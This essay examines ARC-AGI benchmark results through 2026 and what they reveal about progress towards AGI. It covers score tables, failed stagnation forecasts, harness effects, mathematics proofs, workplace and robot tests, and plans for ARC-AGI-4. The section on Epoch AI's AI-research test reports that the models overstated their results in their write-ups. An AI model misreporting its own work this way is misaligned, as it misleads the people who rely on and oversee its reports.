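| ARC-AGI-1 | April 2025 | o3 (as released, medium effort) | 53% |
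| ARC-AGI-1 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | April 2025 | o3 (as released, medium effort) | 2.9% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 competition | Best entry | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
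| ARC-AGI-3 | 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | By December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

The first jump surprised even Chollet, the benchmark's creator. In a statement that Willison (2024) reproduced, he noted that scores on ARC-AGI-1 had taken four years to rise from 0% to 5%, and wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3". OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on the benchmark's public training tasks, and it reached 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power.

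The version of o3 that OpenAI released four months later did worse, and at high effort it often returned no answer. So anyone who followed only OpenAI's released models would have seen a smaller and later improvement. The 24% from the 2025 competition is also not directly comparable with the scores around it, because entrants had to work with very limited computing power.

Each new version of the benchmark brought scores back to near zero. On the day ARC Prize recorded 92.5% for GPT-5.6 on ARC-AGI-2, it recorded 7.8% for the same family of models on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize designs each version around things that current models do badly, so a score near zero at launch mostly shows that the designers succeeded, and doesn't show how long the weakness will last. Even so, people often take the drop as a sign that the earlier success meant little.

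Low scores have lasted for less time with each version of ARC-AGI. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed at 5% or below for four years. The best models' scores rose from about 3% to over 90% in less than 15 months on ARC-AGI-2, and from 0.37% to 62.7% in just over five months on ARC-AGI-3. Some of this acceleration may come from companies paying more attention to the benchmarks.

Scores did not rise for every model. In October 2026, Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 89.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 57.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 0.42% on ARC-AGI-3, about the same as GPT-5.5 had scored in May. Someone who tested only that model on ARC-AGI-3 would have concluded that LLMs were still making no progress, when other LLMs were scoring well over 50%. A low score is evidence about the model tested, and attributing it to LLMs in general requires a further argument.

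### Forecasts that relied on stagnation

In April 2025 a forum writer predicted that on 1 January 2030 AGI would neither exist nor be imminent. The writer gave more than a dozen reasons, starting with the first two ARC-AGI benchmarks and including surveys of experts and the behaviour of the stock market. In the discussion that followed, the writer listed seven models from GPT-2 to o3-mini-high, each with a score of 0.0% on ARC-AGI-2, and said that a chart of these results would mostly be a flat line.

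GPT-2 struggled to write a coherent page, while o3-mini-high could solve competition mathematics problems. A test that gives both zero can't measure the difference between them, so the seven zeros were not evidence that models had stagnated. A commenter argued that low scores within weeks of the launch revealed little because the designers had chosen tasks that models failed. In what turned out to be a good forecast, another commenter suggested that models might "grok" the puzzles in a generation or two and jump to very high scores, as had happened on many other benchmarks.

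A second forum post, written shortly afterwards, described o3's 2.9% score as clear evidence that the best models were far below human-level general intelligence. It predicted that models would be only "somewhat" better in two years, and recommended the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard as the best measure of progress towards AGI that its author knew. Scores on that leaderboard rose far more than the post predicted, well before the two years were up.

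The forecast for 2030 is still unresolved. Its author said in advance that even a 100% score on ARC-AGI-2 would not make a system AGI, and that a high score would show incremental progress. The author can therefore keep the forecast without contradiction, but should be less confident in it because the first reason listed for it no longer holds.

Eggsyntax faced similar evidence a year earlier and handled it better. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* relied partly on LLMs' poor results on "blocks world", a classic planning problem about rearranging stacks of coloured blocks. When researchers disguised the problem by renaming the objects and actions, even the largest models scored almost zero, which suggested that their few successes came from having seen similar problems. Eggsyntax considered this the strongest evidence that making models larger would not be enough, but warned in a footnote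 that the disguise was unfair in places because it used phrases such as "pain object" that go against ordinary English.

In the post, eggsyntax also wrote that the case against LLMs would be stronger if the next generation of models did not improve much at such problems. Four months later, OpenAI's o1-preview did much better on both the plain and the disguised versions, and eggsyntax added a note saying that this should move people significantly towards thinking that LLMs can reason generally. Blocks world was a well-known problem by then, so training on it might explain part of the improvement. But eggsyntax had committed to counting the result as evidence before seeing it, and scores since then have mostly supported the change of mind.

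Some of the post's predictions can now be checked. Eggsyntax gave a 75% chance that LLMs would keep improving at blocks world and ARC as they grew. They did improve, though training them to reason contributed as well as size. Eggsyntax also gave a 10% chance that an LLM on its own would reach 85% on ARC-AGI-1 before a system that combined an LLM with other software. The preview of o3 arguably did so within months, scoring 87.5%, although that run went far over the leaderboard's limit on computing costs. The 65% chance that LLMs with tools would progress to original AI research is harder to score because, as Eggsyntax admitted at the time, the prediction was too vague to test.

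Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, moved towards longer timelines after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. He considered more than puzzle scores, especially progress on software tasks, which had been steady that year but without the leap he had thought possible. His estimates were probabilities for dates some years ahead, so they are not settled either. The later jump in ARC scores does little to refute them, because he did not base them on ARC. Evidence about long software projects would be a much better check.

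Before launching ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation wrongly predicted that even models able to finish the games would need far more moves than people, because they would have to explore more. In the Provider Adapter harness, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. The foundation now thinks the result is closer to all-or-nothing, because once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

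### Why models were failing in May 2026

A low score doesn't show why a model failed, so ARC Prize also looked at how models failed. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 runs of the public games by two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the semi-private games. ARC Prize staff wrote out a correct strategy for each game. They then had AI coding agents compare these strategies with the models' recorded reasoning, looked for patterns across games, and checked the findings by hand.

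They found three common types of failure:

- **Seeing an effect but not its purpose.** In cd82, the game with the paint container, Opus 4.7 knew what both keys did by its sixth move. It never worked out that it should use them to copy the picture in the corner.
- **Mistaking the game for a familiar one.** GPT-5.5 took ls20, which involves key combinations, for the arcade game Breakout, and wasted moves testing that idea.
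- **Winning a level without understanding it.** Opus 4.7 completed the first level of ka59 in 37 moves while believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to match shapes and push them, but it held on to a version of the false theory and never recovered.

Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a theory quickly and stick to it even when it was wrong, while GPT-5.5 thought of more possibilities but couldn't commit to one. In a game based on mirror images, GPT-5.5 correctly described the reflection and then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

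The Decoder expected the analysis to encourage critics who regard LLMs as sophisticated pattern matchers. But the best score rose about 18-fold by early July and 70-fold by the end of that month. Scores should have stayed low if the failures came from a permanent inability to form abstract rules.

The study was a fairly good guide to what later models would improve at, but it gave no indication of when. It suggested that both models were bad at compressing what they saw into a short, correct account of the game. Four months later, ARC Prize examined GPT-6 Astra's runs and found that the model had invented a shorthand for its notes. A single line could record the level, the position of a rotating part and the lengths of several mechanisms, followed by a plan for changing them in order. Opus 5 had already begun to write equations for reflections.

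The study also missed one cause of the low scores. OpenAI says the study inspired it to look at its own model's runs, and it then noticed that the harness was deleting the model's private reasoning after every move. No leading model on the leaderboard for one public game had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels when its reasoning was kept and its history was summarised.

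This may explain some of GPT-5.5's indecision, since a model that loses its reasoning after each move might keep reconsidering what sort of game it is playing. It's hard to be sure, because the foundation's normal tests did not return GPT-5.5's reasoning, so the analysis used a separate run designed to draw out more explicit descriptions. Lost reasoning is a less natural explanation for the trouble Opus 4.7 had, because it held on to a bad theory. The harness also did not always prevent good results, since Astra and Fable 5.2 did well in the Standard version.

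Even a perfect account of why the two models failed could not have predicted how later models would do, because the two were released at about the same time and the study could not show whether their faults were getting rarer. The same analysis of models from six months and a year earlier might have revealed a trend while scores were still below 1%. For example, if older models had not noticed that a key turned the container, then noticing it without understanding what the turning was for would have been progress, although both older and newer models would have scored zero on the game.

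### Does every fix leave new failures?

Someone who agreed with Sotala in 2025 could accept every score in the table and still argue that companies fix whatever weaknesses the popular tests reveal, after which models fail somewhere else. Recent evidence gives this argument some support. Opus 5 gained much less on Ning's private games than on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in the Provider Adapter harness, yet the blogger Zvi, in *AI #197*, judged that it had become less useful in many ways despite its intelligence, and kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most things. That is one user's impression, but it shows that a perfect puzzle score may be of little help in choosing a model for everyday work.

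Paid work is a firmer test. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents 240 real jobs that clients had commissioned from freelancers, along with the original instructions and files, and compares the results with the work the clients accepted. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 met the required standard on 41.25% of the jobs, according to *Cómo evaluar una IA para delegar tareas en empresas de software* in El País (Uruguay). The same model, however, scored 93.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

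However, Opus 5.5 met the standard on only 21.25% of the same jobs, and it scored 93.3% on ARC-AGI-2. The other model scored almost the same on the puzzles but completed nearly twice as many jobs. The two belong to different product lines, so this is not a clean comparison of old and new models. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models have improved only on puzzles and other tests that developers can practise for automatically.

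Sotala's prediction about novel results has failed in mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Sotala had expected high scores in mathematics, because computers can check proofs, but not many discoveries. His doubts about other fields are harder to settle. El País (Uruguay) also describes a laboratory experiment in which an early version of GPT-6.2, with help from specialised tools, designed small proteins to attach to five biological targets. Of the 322 candidates tested, 35 attached to their intended target, including at least one for each of the five. This is a novel result outside mathematics, though still one where an experiment gives a clear answer.

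To decide between the sceptics and their critics, testers would need to measure how often models fail at new tasks, without choosing tasks because models fail them. They could draw 200 everyday requests at random from many people's work, discard those that most people can't do, and give the rest to several generations of models. Each generation should get requests that its developers could not have seen. If the failure rate on these requests stayed the same while scores on published benchmarks kept rising, that would strongly support the sceptics. A failure rate that fell steadily with each generation would count against them, even if it never reached zero.

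Testers could also reword a problem that a model had failed before. The sliding puzzle, for instance, could become a problem about moving patients between hospital rooms, where a patient can move only into an empty room next door. If the model solved only the original puzzle, its developers had probably fixed that example without fixing the underlying weakness.

Some sceptics set a condition that no model can meet while the foundation keeps making new versions of ARC-AGI. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a reaction to that model's low score in July 2026, holds that there is no AGI until models have saturated every version, and perhaps not even then. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. The first scores will probably be low again, since the benchmark is designed to find what current models can't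 do. A better test of the sceptics' view would use a model that the designers had not used when choosing the tasks, and that its developers had finished training before they learned what the tasks looked like.

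## What high scores show and what they leave out

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in the harness that preserved its reasoning. The ARC Prize Foundation called this a major milestone but said in the same report that it was not claiming Astra was AGI. That leaves open what a nearly perfect score does establish, and whether any score could show that a model is AGI.

### How Astra played

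Astra wrote its notes in shorthand. In a game called s5i5, one note reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for three changes, in order, to the mechanisms of colours 8 and 10. Another note pairs each operation with the screen position of its control. In another game, wa30, a note records the turn number, the player's position and direction, and the fact that it is carrying nothing. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models but found Astra's unusually precise and compact.

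A model that has written a game down as a set of operations and their effects can plan before it acts, and planning doesn't count as an action. This probably helps explain why Astra needed so few moves. At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter harness, it beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. The foundation had expected AI to need more moves than people. It says this still holds for programs that try everything, but Astra clearly overturned it for leading models.

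The comparison somewhat favors Astra. The foundation paid human participants for finishing games, not for saving moves, and limited their time, so pressing a key to see what happened was often quicker than thinking. Astra did not face the same time pressure. It is also unclear how much the shorthand contributed, because the Provider Adapter harness preserves private reasoning that the foundation cannot read. Still, the foundation had chosen action counts before launch to measure how much experience a player needs, and by that measure Astra did better than the typical person who finished a level.

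Astra went further in the PRO-LONG harness, which lets a model run code. It played a maze game called tu93 by writing a program for navigation, then others for combat and moving patrols, and one that compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. Opus 4.7 had failed to check its predictions this way in May, when it kept its false theory about teleporting.

### Necessary but not sufficient

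The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By this definition, a system that cannot learn simple games that ordinary people learn is not AGI. Learning these games is necessary for AGI but not sufficient, because people can learn a great deal besides them. Similarly, drivers need to be able to read an eye chart, but reading it doesn't show that they drive well.

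ARC Prize says passing is not enough because the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and closed goals. The same move in the same situation always has the same effect, so a player can learn a rule from one observation. A salesperson who tries the same pitch on two customers may get different results, and needs many more trials to learn whether it works. Each level also has a definite goal, and the game moves on when the player reaches it, while people who write reports or run teams don't get such a clear signal that they have succeeded.

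*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) made a similar objection to the grid puzzles after o3 did well on them. Each puzzle is a very particular kind of problem, with a single correct answer that follows from the simplest rule that fits the examples. Chollet had already said, when he presented o3's result, that ARC-AGI was "not an acid test for AGI". I know of no good reply to this objection. Even Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a looser claim at Astra's launch. Live Science reports that he said people might one day date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to that model.

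The claim that failing rules out AGI is less secure. It depends first on what counts as failing. OpenAI estimates that human testers would average only 48%, so a model that scores 60% has not failed at anything most people can do. The foundation's definition is stricter, since it covers any skill that *a* human can acquire, and each game was completed by at least two people. But if AGI has to match the best player at every game, hardly anyone would meet the standard.

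How much the game scores matter also depends on the definition of AGI. In July, The Algorithmic Bridge asked how GPT-5.6 could do so badly on these games when models of its class were refuting a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Someone who defines AGI by how efficiently a system learns can answer that impressive mathematics doesn't make up for poor results on the games, while someone who defines it by the work a system can do may not care about the games.

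#### Does a failure count if it depends on the harness?

At low reasoning effort, Astra scored 17.5% in the Standard harness, where it loses its private reasoning after every move, and 98.0% in the Provider Adapter harness. The higher score shows that Astra can learn unfamiliar games, so the lower one shows only that it cannot learn them well when it loses that reasoning.

The foundation's view that a future AGI should succeed even then is coherent, since a person who forgot everything each minute could in principle get by with a very good notebook. But a model that fails in the Standard harness may be bad at keeping notes rather than at learning.

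A failure is much stronger evidence if it persists in every set-up that Chollet's rule on harnesses allows. GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of 7.8% did not meet this condition, and The Decoder interprets Chollet's response as conceding that the official test had put OpenAI at a disadvantage. Sol's 38.3% with the two extra settings was better evidence of a real shortfall, because it was still below the human estimate. Like any failure, though, it was provisional, because someone might soon have found better settings, and one success in a fair set-up is enough to refute the claim that a model cannot do something.

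### Long-open problems in mathematics

The strongest evidence that the ability extends beyond puzzles comes from mathematics. In November, Levent Alpöge worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was originally 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines, as Zvi reports in *AI #196*. In September, OpenAI had published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"*

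No model could have memorised these proofs, because they did not yet exist. Practice on similar tasks, another common suspicion about high puzzle scores, can hardly explain a solution to a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve since 1859. According to Faisal, the foundation argues that the two proofs draw on the same abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests, namely acquiring goals, planning, memory and exploration.

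That is plausible for planning, memory and exploration, but less so for acquiring goals. Mathematicians had stated both problems precisely long before AI systems worked on them, whereas an ARC-AGI-3 player has to discover what counts as winning. The proofs do resemble the games in having a definite test of success, since a proof checker either accepts an argument or rejects it. Mathematics therefore shows that AI systems can reason at far greater depth than any puzzle requires, but it is weaker evidence about work in which nobody can say exactly what success would be.

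### Office work and AI research

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of general capability.

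Most of the faults were in judgement. On research tasks, the models stuck with their first attempts, had trouble picking out the key findings, and chose their own output over better human work. They also tended to reuse existing ideas rather than invent new ones. "No task" makes the result sound worse than it is, since 82% is not far from the standard, and two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. Epoch AI chose both the tasks and the standard, and many capable people from outside the organisation might also fall short of that standard.

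Users describe something similar. Zvi thinks GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty telling what the user wanted. At Every, a 30-person company that tries new models on its daily work, nobody who tested this one switched back to it, and staff found that it stopped too soon when building software. Several people with hard problems in mathematics or logic were delighted with it. These impressions come from people who chose to comment, but they fit the contrast between tasks with a clear signal of success and tasks without one.

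The two leading models also change places from one test to the next:

| Test | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 95.8 | 93.8 |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 70.3 | 81.2 |
| Epoch AI's own work, average grade | 65 | about 82 |
| Simulated humanoid robot | 71.0 | 57.5 |

Two models are far too few to show what each benchmark predicts, but the table shows that knowing which model leads on one kind of task may not help predict which leads on another.

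Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, from October 2026, tested invention more directly. Models had to devise an AI training method as good as one that people had recently found and that the models had not seen. Each model's score was the share of the human method's improvement that its own method achieved. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 15% and Claude Fable 5 reached 2%. The models overstated their results in their write-ups, so they fell short in judging their work as well as in finding a good idea.

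Sol had not come close to solving ARC-AGI-3, so we can't infer from its result how a model with a nearly perfect score would do. Epoch AI did test two newer models, but both had already been exposed to the human method. They did better but still did not fully solve the task, which suggests that both thinking of the method and carrying it out were hard.

For more routine research, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI was measuring its own products, though it also reports that people remain central to the work.

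### Robots

Physical tasks reveal a different kind of gap. In November, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave nine language models control of a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera on its head. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* explains that each model wrote and ran code to direct the robot, while separate software kept it balanced. Each model got five practice runs at each of ten household and industrial tasks, during which it could save instructions for itself. It then attempted the task in rooms with a new layout and lighting.

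GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, with 71.0 out of 100 including partial credit, and completed 61 of its 100 attempts. All nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages. But no model put any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes in total. Grasping was the main difficulty, and every model that got a box onto a shelf did so by squeezing it between the robot's palms. In a separate trial, the models had information that a dish was fragile, but seven of the nine broke it at least once.

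This is mainly a gap in physical control, since the models could find their way to the dishes but had trouble picking them up. It also indicates a limit on learning, because no model learned to load the laundry in five practice runs. The broken dishes show that some experiments in a kitchen cannot be undone. ARC-AGI-3 also leaves out this risk, so a player can experiment freely and lose at most some efficiency from a bad move.

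Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* found a similar division in GPT-6 Astra's results on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks. Astra did very well on tasks that required knowledge, such as arranging number tiles into the largest possible number, but struggled with precise movements, such as putting tubes in a rack. It briefly had the highest average score, but another model might have ranked first if RoboDojo had included a few more precision tasks.

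Part of the gap may come from the software between the model and the robot, as it did on ARC-AGI-3. Laurente-Ticong also describes an experiment by a group called Robocurve, in which Astra had to use real robotic arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in five of ten attempts with the original controls, and in all ten with new controls that let it adjust the speed and send several commands at once. The median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. Standing bottles up is much easier than handling laundry, so this doesn't show that better controls would solve the humanoid tasks.

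How much physical control matters also depends on the definition of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues list vision and hearing among their ten domains but not movement, so a system could earn all 100 points without being able to handle objects. The phrase "any skill a human can" in another definition presumably covers physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher.

GPT-6 Astra got a nearly perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 but only 46.1 on the humanoid test, 25 points less than GPT-6.2 Astra. In the Provider Adapter harness, ARC-AGI-3 could show almost none of the improvement between the two models because the older one was already near the top of the scale.

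### ARC-AGI-4

ARC-AGI-4, due in the first quarter of 2027, targets what the foundation calls the "invention gap", according to Faisal. Earlier versions only required people and models to find and apply rules the designers had already thought of. After Astra's result, ARC Prize wrote that it was considering how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.

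Invention is difficult to score. If a test's designers know a good answer, somebody has already had the idea, and later models may learn it. Epoch AI's October test had this problem within a generation of models. If the designers don't know one, they need a way to recognise a good answer nobody expected, which is easy for a mathematical proof but hard for almost anything else.

It is also unclear whether current systems lack the ability to invent. The foundation says AI can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally, which implies that coming up with new ideas is a separate ability. But it is hard to believe that the Riemann hypothesis was resolved without new ideas. Establishing who had an idea first is difficult, too. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method behind its Navier–Stokes proof after hearing of his unpublished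 work with Alpöge, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. A benchmark for invention would have to settle such questions for every task.

### Could any benchmark certify AGI?

The foundation's definition of AGI covers every skill that people can learn, and no finite set of tasks can confirm that a system can learn them all. We trust small samples when we judge people because human abilities tend to correlate, so someone who learns three unrelated jobs quickly will probably learn a fourth. A benchmark could certify AGI only if abilities correlated to a similar degree in AI systems.

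On a podcast by Epoch AI, Greg Burnham, who leads the group's benchmarking team, suggested testing generalisation by keeping two very different benchmarks hidden, one of dull office temp work and one of video games, and seeing whether scores on both rise at the same time. His colleague Tom Adamczewski doubted that generalisation is a single quality, and thought that success at a new video game might be weak evidence of ability at administrative work. Burnham accepted that even a joint rise could be misleading, since a company might happen to train on something that resembled one of the hidden tests.

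The release of GPT-6 Astra gives a rough idea of how his test might turn out. Astra scored about eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness. On the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, which combines many tests, both models scored 61, and Astra fell in the rankings on a set of workplace tasks from 44 occupations, according to Live Science. OpenAI reported improvements of 10% to 20% in several specialised fields. Progress outside ARC-AGI-3 was therefore much smaller and less even than Astra's score on that benchmark suggested.

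Adamczewski would rather drop the term AGI, because AI systems' abilities are so uneven that they could transform the economy before they can do everything people do. He wants testers to choose the capabilities that matter and measure those. This is sensible advice for anyone preparing for AI's effects, but it doesn't help settle whether LLMs can reach AGI.

#### Does the bar move whenever a model clears it?

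A common complaint is that sceptics name a new test whenever a model passes the old one. Chess is the oldest example. Burnham recalled a list of five conditions for AGI that included a high score on Winograd schemas, in which the solver must identify what a pronoun refers to, such as "it" in "The cup didn't fit in the box because it was too small". Models now solve these easily, but people don't generally consider that AGI.

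Changing the standard for AGI can be an honest response to new evidence. Adamczewski said that in 2020 he would have expected AI to have a far greater effect on society by the time it could answer half the questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems that a web search won't solve. When the effect was smaller, he concluded that he had misjudged what the test required. Burnham added that passing a test may still mark real progress, because passing Winograd schemas meant that people could more or less talk to a computer.

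The foundation answers that its bar is supposed to move. The technical report for *ARC-AGI-3* describes the gap between AI and human-level AGI as "definitionally a moving target", so each version must look for the remaining gap. The foundation also said this in advance. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026) reports that when the foundation launched the third version, it announced a plan for yearly versions up to the fifth. The description of the talk *ARC-AGI-2 overview with François Chollet* (2025) states that high scores measure incremental progress and do not show that a system is AGI. This refutes the charge that the foundation changed its terms after Astra's success.

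A harder objection is that if the standard keeps rising, no model can ever meet it. The ARC Prize Foundation has implicitly answered this. It builds its benchmarks from tasks that are relatively easy for people and hard for AI, and in January 2025 it said that future versions would focus on shrinking this gap "towards zero" (ARC Prize, 2025). The process would then end when the designers could no longer find such tasks. That is a reasonable stopping point, but a failure to find tasks is convincing only if the designers have searched hard, and outsiders currently see only the tasks that made it into a benchmark.

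ARC-AGI-4 could also break the rule that makes the series useful, which is that ordinary people can solve the tasks. Most people rarely produce a new idea on demand. If ordinary participants can't do the new tasks, a low score will no longer show that a model lacks an ability most people have. The foundation can avoid this by keeping only the tasks that ordinary participants can complete, as it did before. It could also publish how many candidate tasks its designers tried, and what share of the ones people found easy were still hard for the best models. If that share fell from one version to the next, outsiders could see the gap between people and models narrowing, even if models scored near zero on each new benchmark at first.
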